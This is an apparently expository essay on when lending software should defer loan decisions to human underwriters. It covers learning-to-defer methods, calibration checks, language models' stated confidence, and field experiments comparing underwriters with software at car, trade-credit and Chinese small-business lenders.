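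That result assumes reviewers who are always right. When Singh and colleagues allowed for mistakes, the savings held only if reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. That is a hard standard for underwriters to meet, because nobody can foresee which borrowers will fall ill or lose their jobs. Among files with a 20% default probability, an underwriter who approves everyone is wrong 20% of the time, and can do better only by refusing some of the future defaulters without also refusing too many borrowers who would repay.

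### Learning to defer

The rules so far apply one value of r to everybody, but an underwriter may be good at judging the self-employed and poor at judging recent graduates. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, a method that takes such differences into account. The paper gives the example of a program that detects skin cancer but does badly on a kind of melanoma that has no pigment. Under Chow's rule, the program would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the program should decide.

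For a lender, the method would work like this:

1. The bank collects past applications. For each one it needs the data that the software uses, an underwriter's decision, and whether the borrower repaid.
2. For each application, the software produces a default probability and a chance of passing the file on.
3. The training program scores the two of them as a team. If the software keeps a file, the software's error counts. If it passes the file on, the underwriter's error counts, plus a charge for the review.
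4. The training program adjusts both of the software's outputs to make the total smaller, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

In symbols, training minimizes the sum over all applications of

(1 − s) × software's error + s × (underwriter's error + review charge),

where s is 1 if the software passes the file on and 0 if it keeps it.

Suppose the software's errors cost the bank an average of $600 per seasonal worker, while underwriters' errors cost $450 because they read the tax returns. For applicants with thin credit files, the averages are $650 and $640, because underwriters have little to read. If a review costs $40, referring a seasonal worker saves the bank $110 and referring an applicant with a thin file loses it $30, yet a bank that chose cases only by the software's uncertainty would refer the thin files first.

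Learning to defer in effect estimates a separate r for each kind of applicant. Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's expected error is the same on every case, the method is equivalent to letting the model decline to decide at a fixed penalty. For a bank that already has a model, they offered a simple version that keeps the model's score and looks for the two thresholds that give the best combined result from model and reviewer. In their experiments, deferring improved accuracy, fairness or both, even when the reviewers were biased or inconsistent. But they simulated the reviewers, because real decisions with known outcomes were hard to obtain.

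### Why lenders rarely have the data for it

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case. A bank that refers only doubtful files to underwriters has human decisions on only those files. It can't fill in the missing decisions by assuming that underwriters would treat ordinary files the same way, because it didn't choose the reviewed files at random.

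Researchers have had to simulate human reviewers to test these methods on bank data. *FiFAR* (2023) is a data set of a million artificial applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones, with artificial reviewer decisions. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses the same applications to test a method that stays within limits on reviewers' time. The original method considers each file separately, so it would send the whole queue to one underwriter if that person were slightly better than the rest at everything.

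Selective labels are a bigger problem in lending than in medicine, because the training program cannot score an underwriter's refusal. One workaround is to treat the underwriters' decisions as correct. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) examines systems that do this. If most reviewers misjudge a particular group, the system starts out performing worse for that group, and in their model further training doesn't narrow the gap.

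The outcomes also arrive late. A five-year car loan may default in its third year. By the time a bank learns how well its 2023 underwriters judged seasonal workers, some of those underwriters have left, and the bank may have changed its policy rules twice. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system learns from delayed human answers that it sees only for the cases it deferred, while reviewers work through a backlog. In that setting the delay ends when the reviewer answers, whereas a bank gets its underwriter's answer within days but may not learn for years whether it was right.

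Leitão and colleagues also warn that because training lets the software specialize in the files it keeps, it never properly learns the others. If half the underwriters are off sick, the software has to decide cases it is bad at, and its scores on those cases don't help the underwriters who remain. The researchers suggest training an ordinary model on all the cases first and then learning separately which ones to refer.

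A bank could achieve much of this with less. It could keep its existing model, send underwriters a small random sample of ordinary files along with the doubtful ones, and estimate r for a few broad groups such as the self-employed. This would fix the shortage of human decisions, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Good calibration can't replace this kind of data. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) examines rules for combining predictions from people and software that all give perfectly calibrated probabilities. The only rules guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the team's worst member are those that essentially always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain. Any other rule will be less accurate than every member in some settings, so a bank has to find out how the errors of its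 own underwriters and its own model overlap.

### Errors that raise no flag

Every referral rule starts from the model's score, p. A score near the cut-off shows that an applicant resembles past borrowers, some of whom repaid and some of whom didn't. It doesn't show whether the facts in the file are true or whether the past is still a good guide. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which uses consumer credit as a case study, similarly notes that a warning flag shows only the model's uncertainty about its own prediction, and that nobody has an outcome to compare the prediction with at the time of the decision.

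Wrong data is the simplest example. The caretaker earns $2,900 a month, but the document software reads $9,200, so the model returns a default probability of 3% and the loan is approved without review. That probability may be right for a caretaker who earns $9,200. Wrong data can also lead to a refusal. The woman whose namesake has a court judgment may score so far into the refusal range that no underwriter sees her application.

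A change in the economy can make every score inaccurate at once. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate at each score. An applicant the model scores at 7% now has a true default probability of 14%, just past the break-even point, so the bank loses money on average by approving the loan. But 7% is below the lower edge of the referral band, so nobody reviews the file.

Some types of borrower are missing from the training data, either because they are new, such as people who live on income from delivery apps, or because the bank has always refused them. The model still estimates their default probability from patterns it learned from other people, and that estimate may be far from the cut-off.

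Forgery is the hardest of these to pick out, because the forger is trying to avoid a referral. Someone who fakes a payslip will probably choose an income comfortably above what the loan requires. Forged applications may therefore be scarcest near the cut-off, where underwriters review applications.

Banks have three common checks for errors in automated underwriting. They compare predicted default rates with actual ones (a calibration test), flag applications unlike those in the training data (an out-of-range check), and flag cases where two or more models disagree.

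| Source of error | Calibration test | Out-of-range check | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data in one file | Misses it | Catches an absurd income, misses a plausible one | Catches it if each model reads the document separately, misses it if they share the figure |
| Changed economy | Catches it once enough loans have gone bad | Misses it if the applicants look the same as before | Misses it if the models learned from the same years |
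| Missing type of borrower | Misses a small group, or one the bank always refuses | Catches it if the difference shows in the data fields | Often catches it, since models extend patterns differently |
| Forged documents | Shows a rise in defaults later, but not the cause | Misses a careful forgery | Misses it unless one model has another source, such as the applicant's bank account |

### Calibration and out-of-range checks in practice

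To test calibration, a bank sorts its loans by predicted default probability and counts the defaults in each group. Of 400 loans given a 5% probability, about 20 should default. Chance alone could easily make that 15 or 25, but 40 would mean the predictions are too low. The test is weak on small groups. Of 40 delivery riders given a 10% probability, about four should default, but seven might be due to chance.

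An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If 200 of the 400 borrowers default at a rate of 8% and the other 200 at 2%, there are still 20 defaults, and the model passes even though it underestimates the risk of half the borrowers. The bank can look for such errors by splitting the groups further, but each split leaves fewer loans in each group.

A model that ranks borrowers well may still give poor probabilities. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They often judge the probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, where lower is better. In *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026), the model with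 the best AUC had a Brier score of 0.23. Two others that barely ranked better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.60, scored around 0.18. A bank that chose its model on ranking alone would start with the wrong probabilities for the referral rule. The bank can fix this fairly easily by adjusting the probabilities to match observed default rates, without much changing the order of the applicants.

Singh and colleagues used conformal prediction, which combines a test for doubt with an out-of-range check. The method returns a set of answers that should contain the right one for, say, 90% of cases. For a loan, a set containing only "repays" or only "defaults" gives a clear prediction. A set containing both means the case is ambiguous, and an empty set means the applicant doesn't look much like either kind of past borrower. The bank refers the ambiguous and empty cases to a human reviewer.

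In its ordinary form, the guarantee covers 90% of all applicants. Because most people repay, the method can meet that target while covering a much smaller share of those who don't. On the Taiwanese credit card data, it covered only 57.7% of the defaulters. Setting the standard separately for defaulters and for everyone else raised that to 90.3% but increased referrals. Across the 15 data sets, the separate standards sent an average of 38% of cases to people, and a more cautious variant sent 72%, compared with 15% in the example month.

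### Whether a language model's stated confidence is a usable trigger

A bank can also ask a language model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, and refer files with low scores to a human reviewer. This costs little and works even when the vendor hides the model's inner workings. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly against relying on these scores alone.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) reports the test closest to a loan decision. It gave eight models tasks that included applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. The model first predicted whether the lender had approved an application, then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied how accurate the prediction was likely to be, told the model, and worked out the accuracy at which each model passed half of its cases to a person.

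That threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would hand off most cases even if they were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted it. For example, GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, while the larger GPT-5-mini, from the same family, had one of 53%. When the models had to estimate their own accuracy, they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but only because its errors offset each other. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on the loan task and overestimated it by up to 27 on a task about toxic comments.

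Better instructions helped. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of a referral, which by a version of Chow's rule means referring every case where the chance of being right is below 75%. Given that figure and time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Further training on worked examples brought a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100%. Without the information about accuracy, however, this model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic on it correctly. So a language model can learn the referral formula quite easily and still lack a sound probability to put into it.

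The loan task also measures how well models imitate a lender, because the right answer was the lender's past decision, not whether the borrower repaid. Two earlier papers cover outcomes more directly, but with models that are now old and small. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), three language models predicted loan repayment with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67, against 0.73 for LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method. Averaging the best language model with LightGBM gave 0.70, which was worse than LightGBM alone. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) is more encouraging. Across 31 data sets, language models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, but the more extreme ones tended to be more accurate, so they could still help to sort cases for review. This worked best on tasks where the model was already good.

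Banks are more likely to use language models to read documents, where the evidence is stronger. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested GPT-4o on fields from business invoices, and it got about a quarter of them wrong. The model's stated confidence separated right from wrong readings with an AUC of 0.69. Asking it five times and counting how often the answers agreed gave an AUC of only 0.74. Kumar then had the model read each document twice, once filling in a list of fields and once listing whatever it found on the page. The first method tends to invent values for missing fields and the second tends to overlook inconspicuous ones, so a disagreement between them suggests an error. Combining these disagreements with measures of the scan's legibility raised the AUC to 0.93. When the least certain 20% of fields went to a person, 99.1% of the rest were right. That is about two mistakes in 214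 fields, so a handful more would change the figure a lot.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Singaporean bank OCBC, reports a larger test of two newer models on invoices and advertising order forms. The researchers measured what share of fields a bank could accept without review if it tolerated errors in at most 10% of the accepted fields. When they relied on the models' stated confidence, the share was between 0.1% and 7%. Asking a model repeatedly did no better, because a model that misreads a document often misreads it the same way every time. In one case, a model gave the time of printing as the date of issue, with a stated confidence of 94%. The researchers then added checks on legibility, on where each value usually sits on similar forms, and on whether the other model read the same value. With these checks, 49% to 72% of fields could be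 accepted at the same tolerance, and most forms with an unfamiliar layout were sent to a person.

A 10% error tolerance is loose for a loan. If software takes five figures from an applicant's papers and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of files contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. A 5% tolerance lowers that to about 23%, but the method of Jin and colleagues then clears only 28% to 68% of fields.

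Better models may state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two models Jin and colleagues used, came last with a Brier score of 0.367 (lower is better). Someone who guessed at random and admitted it would score 0.1875, and four other models also did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. A bank therefore can't know whether a model's stated confidence is reliable without testing that model. The cheaper models that banks might prefer for reading millions of payslips may well be the less reliable ones.

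Strong models can also badly misjudge their chances on tasks at the edge of their ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 62%, and it settled about 10%. Mathematics is very different from lending, but part of the gap probably comes from the selection. A model that picks the cases it rates highest will pick many that it rates too highly, just as a bank that approves the applicants with the best scores will approve people whose scores are good by mistake.

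Results on other financial tasks are mixed. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests a separate estimate of uncertainty on language models' answers to financial questions. To bring accuracy up to 95%, people would still have to review 78% or 79% of the answers. *VERA-8B* (2026), which looks for audit risks in company filings, handled 258 of 310 filings without a person and got about five of them wrong. But it failed the statistical test its developers had set for guaranteeing that error rate in future.

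Someone can check how software read a document the same day, which is a large advantage over credit judgement. Jin and colleagues note that banks already have to check samples of processed documents, including those that software accepted, so they keep getting new correct answers. A bank could use these to reset its referral threshold every few weeks, but it has to wait years to learn whether a default probability of 12% was right.

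## Whether people decide difficult loans better than software

Few banks have measured whether their underwriters reduce expected losses by enough to cover the cost of a review. Some lenders have come close to measuring this, either by splitting applications at random between people and software or by letting only some staff change the software's decisions, but their results conflict. Software outperformed underwriters at an American car lender. Suppliers who could adjust credit limits set by software did better than suppliers who couldn't. Officers at a Chinese small-business lender did about as well as their software, coming out slightly ahead or slightly behind depending on one assumption about interest rates.

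### Two million car loan applications

The largest test took place at a US lender that buys loans from car dealers, mostly loans to people with poor credit. Dealers send a customer's application to several lenders at once. According to *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), an early draft of the study, this lender typically bid against three to ten others. Its underwriters decide both whether to lend and at what price, and they lose the loan if they price it too high. Interest averaged about 19% a year, and nearly 23% of borrowers defaulted.

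In 2013 the lender introduced software that could do the underwriter's whole job. It kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application to an underwriter or the software with equal probability. *Rise of the Machines* covers about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers in 40 states, which led to about 140,000 loans.

The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of what the lender paid for them, after discounting later payments. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, or 10.2% more profit. On a loan that cost the lender $10,000, that is about $2,910 instead of $2,640. The software charged 0.44 of a percentage point more interest, yet its borrowers defaulted 6.8% less often, at about 219 in every 1,000 compared with 235 for the underwriters. Higher rates normally go with riskier borrowers, so the software was probably also better at choosing borrowers.

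About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended. For those, the researchers estimated future payments with a model trained on older loans, which had a moderate AUC of 0.71. The software's lead doesn't depend on these estimates, because among the roughly 18,900 loans that had reached the end of their original term, it still led by 2.5 points on profit and 1.7 points on default.

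Splitting the applications at random also avoids the problem of selective labels when comparing the two methods, because nobody has to know how the refused applicants would have behaved. Both sides drew from the same mix of people and made about the same number of loans, so a side that turned away too many good borrowers would have earned less in total. However, the researchers didn't have the failed applications, so they couldn't confirm that the two halves started out alike. Sasha Indarte of the Wharton School raised this when discussing *Rise of the Machines* at a conference in 2021.

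The software that outperformed the underwriters was fairly simple. The online appendix to *Rise of the Machines* describes it as a regression equation, a standard statistical tool that gives each fact about the borrower a weight. The underwriters worked from a printed guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with one interest rate for everyone in a tier. Some of the gap in performance may therefore come from the difference between a formula and a coarse set of tiers. The gap might have been smaller if the underwriters had used a better guide, or larger if the software had used modern machine learning.

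### Where the gap widened

The software's lead varied a great deal with the borrower. The appendix splits the loans into thirds by credit score and by debt payments as a share of income, and gives the software's lead in profit, in percentage points of the money invested:

| | High debt payments | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
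| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The software's lead is biggest for borrowers with weak credit scores and heavy debts, whom many banks would send to an underwriter. The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* describes software and underwriters as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. That slightly overstates the underwriters' performance, since they trailed by about two and a half points even among borrowers with the best scores.

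The researchers also measured complexity directly. Using more than 15 years of loans from before the experiment, they calculated how far a default forecast typically missed for each type of loan, and counted a loan as complex if the miss was large. Risky loans tend to be complex in this sense. If a default probability p is correct, the expected gap between forecast and outcome is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at a probability of 10% and 0.42 at 30%. Even after the researchers allowed for the chance of default, the software's lead grew with complexity, which suggests that underwriters struggle with loans that are hard to forecast.

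A loan can also be hard because the deciding fact, like the roofer's contracts for next summer, isn't in any data field, and the complexity measure used here doesn't capture that. Underwriters at this lender received applications from dealers and never met the customers, although the early draft mentions that dealers sometimes passed on extra information. The underwriters were mostly competing with software at combining numbers, which software does best.

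### The loans just below 125%

The lender's loan-to-value policy required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. The higher rate made the lender's bid less likely to win.

Underwriters' loans clustered just below the limit of 125% of the car's value. Their borrowers there had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than their borrowers elsewhere, yet the underwriters undercut the software's interest rates by 0.27 percentage points more there than just above the limit. Between 124.5% and 125%, the software's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', and its profit was 7.5 points higher, nearly three times its usual lead. The researchers found no signs that anyone had inflated the cars' values to fit loans under the limit.

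Pay is the obvious explanation. According to Indarte's slides, underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who lost an auction by bidding 126% would earn nothing from it, but would earn the $41 by winning the same customer at 124.9%. The quarterly payment should have discouraged this, but apparently it wasn't enough.

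A bank examiner who counted policy exceptions could miss the loans bunched just under the loan-to-value limit, because none of them broke the rule. The count would look healthy even though some of the worst loans were just inside the limit. Software that raised the rate a little for each extra point of loan-to-value would remove the reason to keep loans just under the limit.

Indarte also pointed out that underwriters' pay might explain the complexity result. If a complicated file gives an underwriter more room to justify a generous bid, the gap would widen on complex loans even if cognitive limits played no part. One could test this by checking whether the crowding below 125% was stronger among complex loans.

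Although the experiment was large, it covered only one lender with high-risk borrowers in a bidding market. It compared people with software and did not test whether underwriters could improve on the software's answer after seeing it. Indarte also doubted that the result would carry over to small-business loans, where soft information matters more.

### Car loans after the pandemic began

The software also had the advantage of a fairly calm economy. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied what happened to car loans when the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted it. US lenders that bundle car loans and sell them to investors have to publish data on each loan, including whether software or a person made the decision. Some lenders automated many more loans above a certain credit score. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing them is close to running an experiment.

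Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between loans approved by software and loans approved by underwriters before the pandemic. Afterwards, the loans approved by software defaulted more. Underwriters had responded to the pandemic by lending smaller amounts, for shorter terms and at lower loan-to-value ratios. Khoei suggests that they expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit, and that they gave less weight to credit scores that payment holidays had raised.

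The thresholds sit at fairly high scores, so Khoei also compared lenders that had automated everything with lenders that used both methods. The fully automated lenders did worse after the pandemic began, and the extra defaults came mainly from borrowers with low incomes, low scores and large loans relative to the car's value. In the randomised experiment, software had its biggest lead on the same kind of borrower. Both results can be right, because software weighs the usual warning signs better than people do until the link between those signs and default changes.

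This evidence is weaker than a random split would provide, especially the comparison between lenders, which may differ in other ways. Interest rates on the automated loans also rose, which could have caused some of the defaults. The defaults weren't entirely a software failure either, because managers can tighten a cut-off within days, long before anyone retrains the model. The practical lesson may be more about staffing. Lenders that used both methods moved few loans to underwriters because their underwriters were already busy and hiring took time.

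### Suppliers who could adjust the score

In the car loan experiment, a person replaced the software. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when a person can adjust the software's answer.

The lenders in this experiment were companies that sell goods to other companies on trade credit, which lets the buyer pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores business customers with a neural network (a type of machine learning) and recommends a credit limit for each. Many had internal controls that restricted how far staff could depart from the recommendation. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of 428 lenders, chosen at random, a new slider that started at the recommended limit. The instructions told staff to move it if they had expertise or private information about the customer. Neither group knew about the experiment.

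Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than lenders without it. They didn't lend more in total, but reallocated credit through many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that went past due fell by 13% more than in the control group. Fewer debts went to collection agencies, and their customers' scores at Experian, a separate credit bureau, improved by two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

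Nearly all of the gain came from private companies that had no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies, or for private ones with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn page. Apparently the software had already made full use of the public information, and the staff knew something extra only about customers with little of it. Suppliers learn such things through ordinary dealings with customers. In one comment on file, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days from the start.

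Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider did worse on late payment than those without it. Costello and colleagues suspect that staff accepted the extra risk to win sales, since orders rose 68% more at lenders with the slider. An effect that large within two months is hard to believe, and they could measure orders only for each lender as a whole. But the worse results on contested customers resemble those of underwriters bidding for car loans.

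The 13% is the closest thing in this literature to a measured r, but it has several limitations. A "default" here is a bill that has gone up to 30 days late, which is much less serious than a car repossession. Two months is also a short window. The control group also departed from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and provides little evidence about software on its own. The comparisons between customer groups were not registered in advance, although theory about hard-to-assess borrowers guided the choice of groups.

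### A Chinese lender that let officers overrule the software

A lender to small businesses in Zhejiang province, China, has tried three arrangements. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, newly hired officers have made the final decision after seeing the software's recommendation. The lender brought people back partly because a government cap on interest rates kept the software from charging risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. The software refused those borrowers instead, and the business stopped growing as fast as the lender wanted.

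Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The software had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. The officers also lent more than it suggested (about 162,000 yuan on average against 127,000), charged less interest (14.5% against 18.2%) and allowed more time to repay.

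Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with its estimated profit under the software's terms. The officers reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent, though their median effect was a gain of 0.02%. They improved on the software in 52% of cases, but their worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained.

To estimate the return on loans that the software recommended refusing, the first version of the paper used the high interest rate that the software had suggested along with its refusal. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation of the same data, assumed instead that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. The officers' average contribution then became +0.21%, with a median of 0.18%, and they did better than the software on 57% of loans. They went from losing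 about 220 yuan a loan to gaining about 1,040 yuan, or roughly $145. The second assumption is more sensible, since a refused borrower pays no interest. But because the result changes sign with this one assumption, the officers and the software are best read as about level.

Miao Liu, an accounting researcher at Boston College, identified a more serious problem in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), a set of discussion slides. The method assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the software's. Suppose the software recommends refusing a borrower but suggests a loan amount of 120,000 yuan, and an officer lends 160,000. The borrower defaults and the lender loses 80,000. The method assigns the software a loss of 60,000, so the officer looks only 20,000 worse, although following the refusal would have avoided the entire loss. When such a loan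 is repaid, the method errs in the software's favor by assigning it profit from a borrower it would have refused. Liu also noted that the data leave out everyone the officers refused, including people the software would have approved.

### When the officers helped and when they hurt

The officers' average contribution matters less than how it varies between loans. Chen and colleagues had the officers' written comments and records of when each decision was made, who made it and how busy that person was. The table gives some of the December 2025 results. The last column shows how the officers' contribution differed from that on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

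| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
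| Officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| Last half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |

The first two rows are the kind of soft information that defenders of loan officers have in mind. One officer recorded that a client with a pending court case was the plaintiff, and another that a food manufacturer's son was willing to share the interest payments. On an average loan, a note about family support is associated with about 1,400 yuan of extra profit. But these notes are uncommon, and two of the most harmful circumstances, complicated files and pressure over numbers, are among the most frequent. Loans elsewhere make a file complicated, and the software already has data on all those debts. The lender caused some of the pressure by putting up a large screen that showed each officer's approvals in real time.

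These are associations, and officers may write a long note mainly when they already have a good case. The effects are also small compared with the variation between loans. In the 2026 version, no regression on a single circumstance explained more than 2.4% of the variation in the officers' contribution.

On 1 July 2024 the lender began judging its officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans from the past twelve months. The change gives some evidence of how pay affects officers' decisions. According to the 2026 figures, the penalty for a shared hometown shrank from 1.57 points in the first half of the year to 0.31 in the second, and the gain from family support grew from 0.20 to 0.79. Officers seem to have become less willing to do favours and more careful with what they heard. But the penalty for deciding at peak hours rose from zero to 0.60, and the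 penalty for being behind colleagues rose from 0.60 to 0.94. Officers who have to think harder about quality probably tire faster, and half of their evaluation still depended on volume. All officers switched on the same day, so other changes in the second half of the year may have contributed.

### Reading the same file twice

In an earlier paper, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), Miao Liu studied a small-business lender and could see all the coded data that its officers had. Liu separated the part of each decision that this data explained from the part that came from soft information. A machine-learning model used the coded data substantially better than the officers did. Chen and colleagues report that Liu, in a later version, attributed this to officers using fewer facts, adding them up in a simple way, and giving too much weight to whatever stood out.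 For example, an officer might mark down every applicant with a missed payment by about the same amount, even though a missed payment means much less for someone with large savings.

At the Zhejiang lender, officers contributed about half a point less on loans where they asked applicants for hard data that the software had already processed. In discussing this, Chen and colleagues quote the view that, with ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model".

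A study of LendingClub, an American online lender, seems to contradict this. LendingClub's software set interest rates, and staff then verified the details of some borrowers, including some picked at random. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, matched verified and unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles in data from 2007 to 2020. Verified borrowers got higher rates, and the increases predicted defaults that the software's rates had missed. Because a higher rate can itself cause a default, the researchers used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate the two effects. They concluded that the staff were mostly detecting risk. They argue that staff worked from the same information as the software but processed it differently, and may also have been cautious for their own reasons.

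That would be the strongest evidence that people add something even with no new facts. However, LendingClub didn't choose everyone it verified at random, and matching can account only for details in the data. If the company verified borrowers because of a warning sign that isn't in the data, they would default more even if the reviewers added no insight. Verification may also turn up new facts, such as a payslip that doesn't match the form. Woo and colleagues' poster explains the design but gives no effect sizes in its text, so it is hard to know how much a second opinion helped.

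People can also use a score as a starting point for their own work. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a randomised trial at a bank that made small-business loans through credit committees. Committees that received a computer score worked more productively, passed fewer cases up to managers and made more profitable loans. They also worked harder when they knew they would receive the score only after giving a first opinion. Knowing that their opinion could soon be checked against a score seems to have been enough to increase their effort, so the score partly solves the agency problem.

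### Why the results differ

It helps to set out what the people in each study had to work with.

| Study | What the person knew that the software didn't | Person's role | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rise of the Machines* | Little | Took the software's place | Software, especially on difficult loans |
| Khoei, before the pandemic | Little | Took the software's place | Neither |
| Khoei, after it began | Probably that jobs were at risk and scores were misleading | Took the software's place | Underwriters |
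| Costello and colleagues | The customer's dealings with the supplier | Adjusted the software's limit | People with software, on obscure private firms |
| Chen and colleagues | What came up in a half-hour interview | Had the final decision | About level |
| Woo and colleagues | Perhaps documents from verification | Adjusted the software's rate | People with software |

Access to information is the explanation that best fits these results. People did worse than the software when both had the same facts and better when they had facts it lacked. In the trade credit experiment, people's advantage disappeared when the customer had a public profile. In the car loan market, people gained an advantage when the news began to matter more than the credit record. Wang's older study of Chinese cash loans also fits, since the officers read references and notes that the algorithm didn't use.

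Having a person work with the software instead of replacing it makes less difference than one might expect. In theory, a person who sees a good recommendation should do at least as well as the recommendation, but only if they depart from it when they know something relevant that the software doesn't, and otherwise accept it. The Zhejiang officers overrode a refusal on most of the loans they approved, and favours, targets and fatigue seem to have cancelled out much of what they gained from interviews. Tian Lu's experiment with loan evaluators, described by ASU News, also found that too many overrides did harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites research in which most lender overrides did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already ahead.

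How loan officers use the information they have depends on how they are paid. A son's offer to share the interest payments may be a sound reason to lend, or an excuse for an officer who needs more approvals to meet a target. The lender can't easily tell which, because soft information is hard to check. Paying for loan quality reduces the problem, but the pay change in Zhejiang and the quarterly bonus at the car lender both suggest that the problem remains when pay also depends on volume.

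In both the car loan experiment and the Zhejiang data, people do worse on complicated files, but nobody has yet measured how much of that comes from limited attention and how much from the extra room a complicated file leaves for a generous reading. A bank could relieve limited attention with better tools and shorter queues, while preventing generous readings would require changing pay or having someone else decide.

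### Which hard loans to send to a person

Banks usually refer a file to an underwriter because the software's prediction is uncertain. This evidence suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to do so. It is hard to predict whether an applicant near the cut-off will repay, and underwriters do worst on loans that are hard to predict. If the underwriter will only reread the credit report, the bank would do better to set a single cut-off and let the software decide.

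A referral makes sense when the underwriter can find out a specific fact. For the nurse with no credit history, that could be two years of rent payments, if the underwriter asks for them. For the woman whose namesake has a court judgment, it is the court record. None of the experiments tested identity mix-ups or conflicting documents, but in these cases the underwriter has to settle a question of fact rather than make a better forecast. The software probably knows about all the debts of a borrower with five other loans and weighs them better than an expert would, even though the case seems suited to an expert.

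Policy exceptions need more care than they usually get. A customer of twenty years who wants to borrow more than the rule allows may well deserve the loan. But the person deciding shouldn't earn anything from the decision, and the bank should look at loans just under the limit as well as those over it.

A bank could also require underwriters to record which fact missing from the data justified an override. Chen and colleagues could measure the value of soft information only because the Zhejiang officers wrote comments. If one kind of fact, such as family support, keeps proving useful, the bank can add it to the application form so that the software can use it on every file.

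The surest way for a bank to find out whether its own underwriters help is to copy the car lender and split its referrals at random, with software deciding half of them. The catch is the number of loans needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the car lender's (a default rate of 21.9% against 23.5%), at the usual 5% level of significance, each side needs roughly

15.7 × 0.227 × 0.773 ÷ 0.016² ≈ 10,800 loans.

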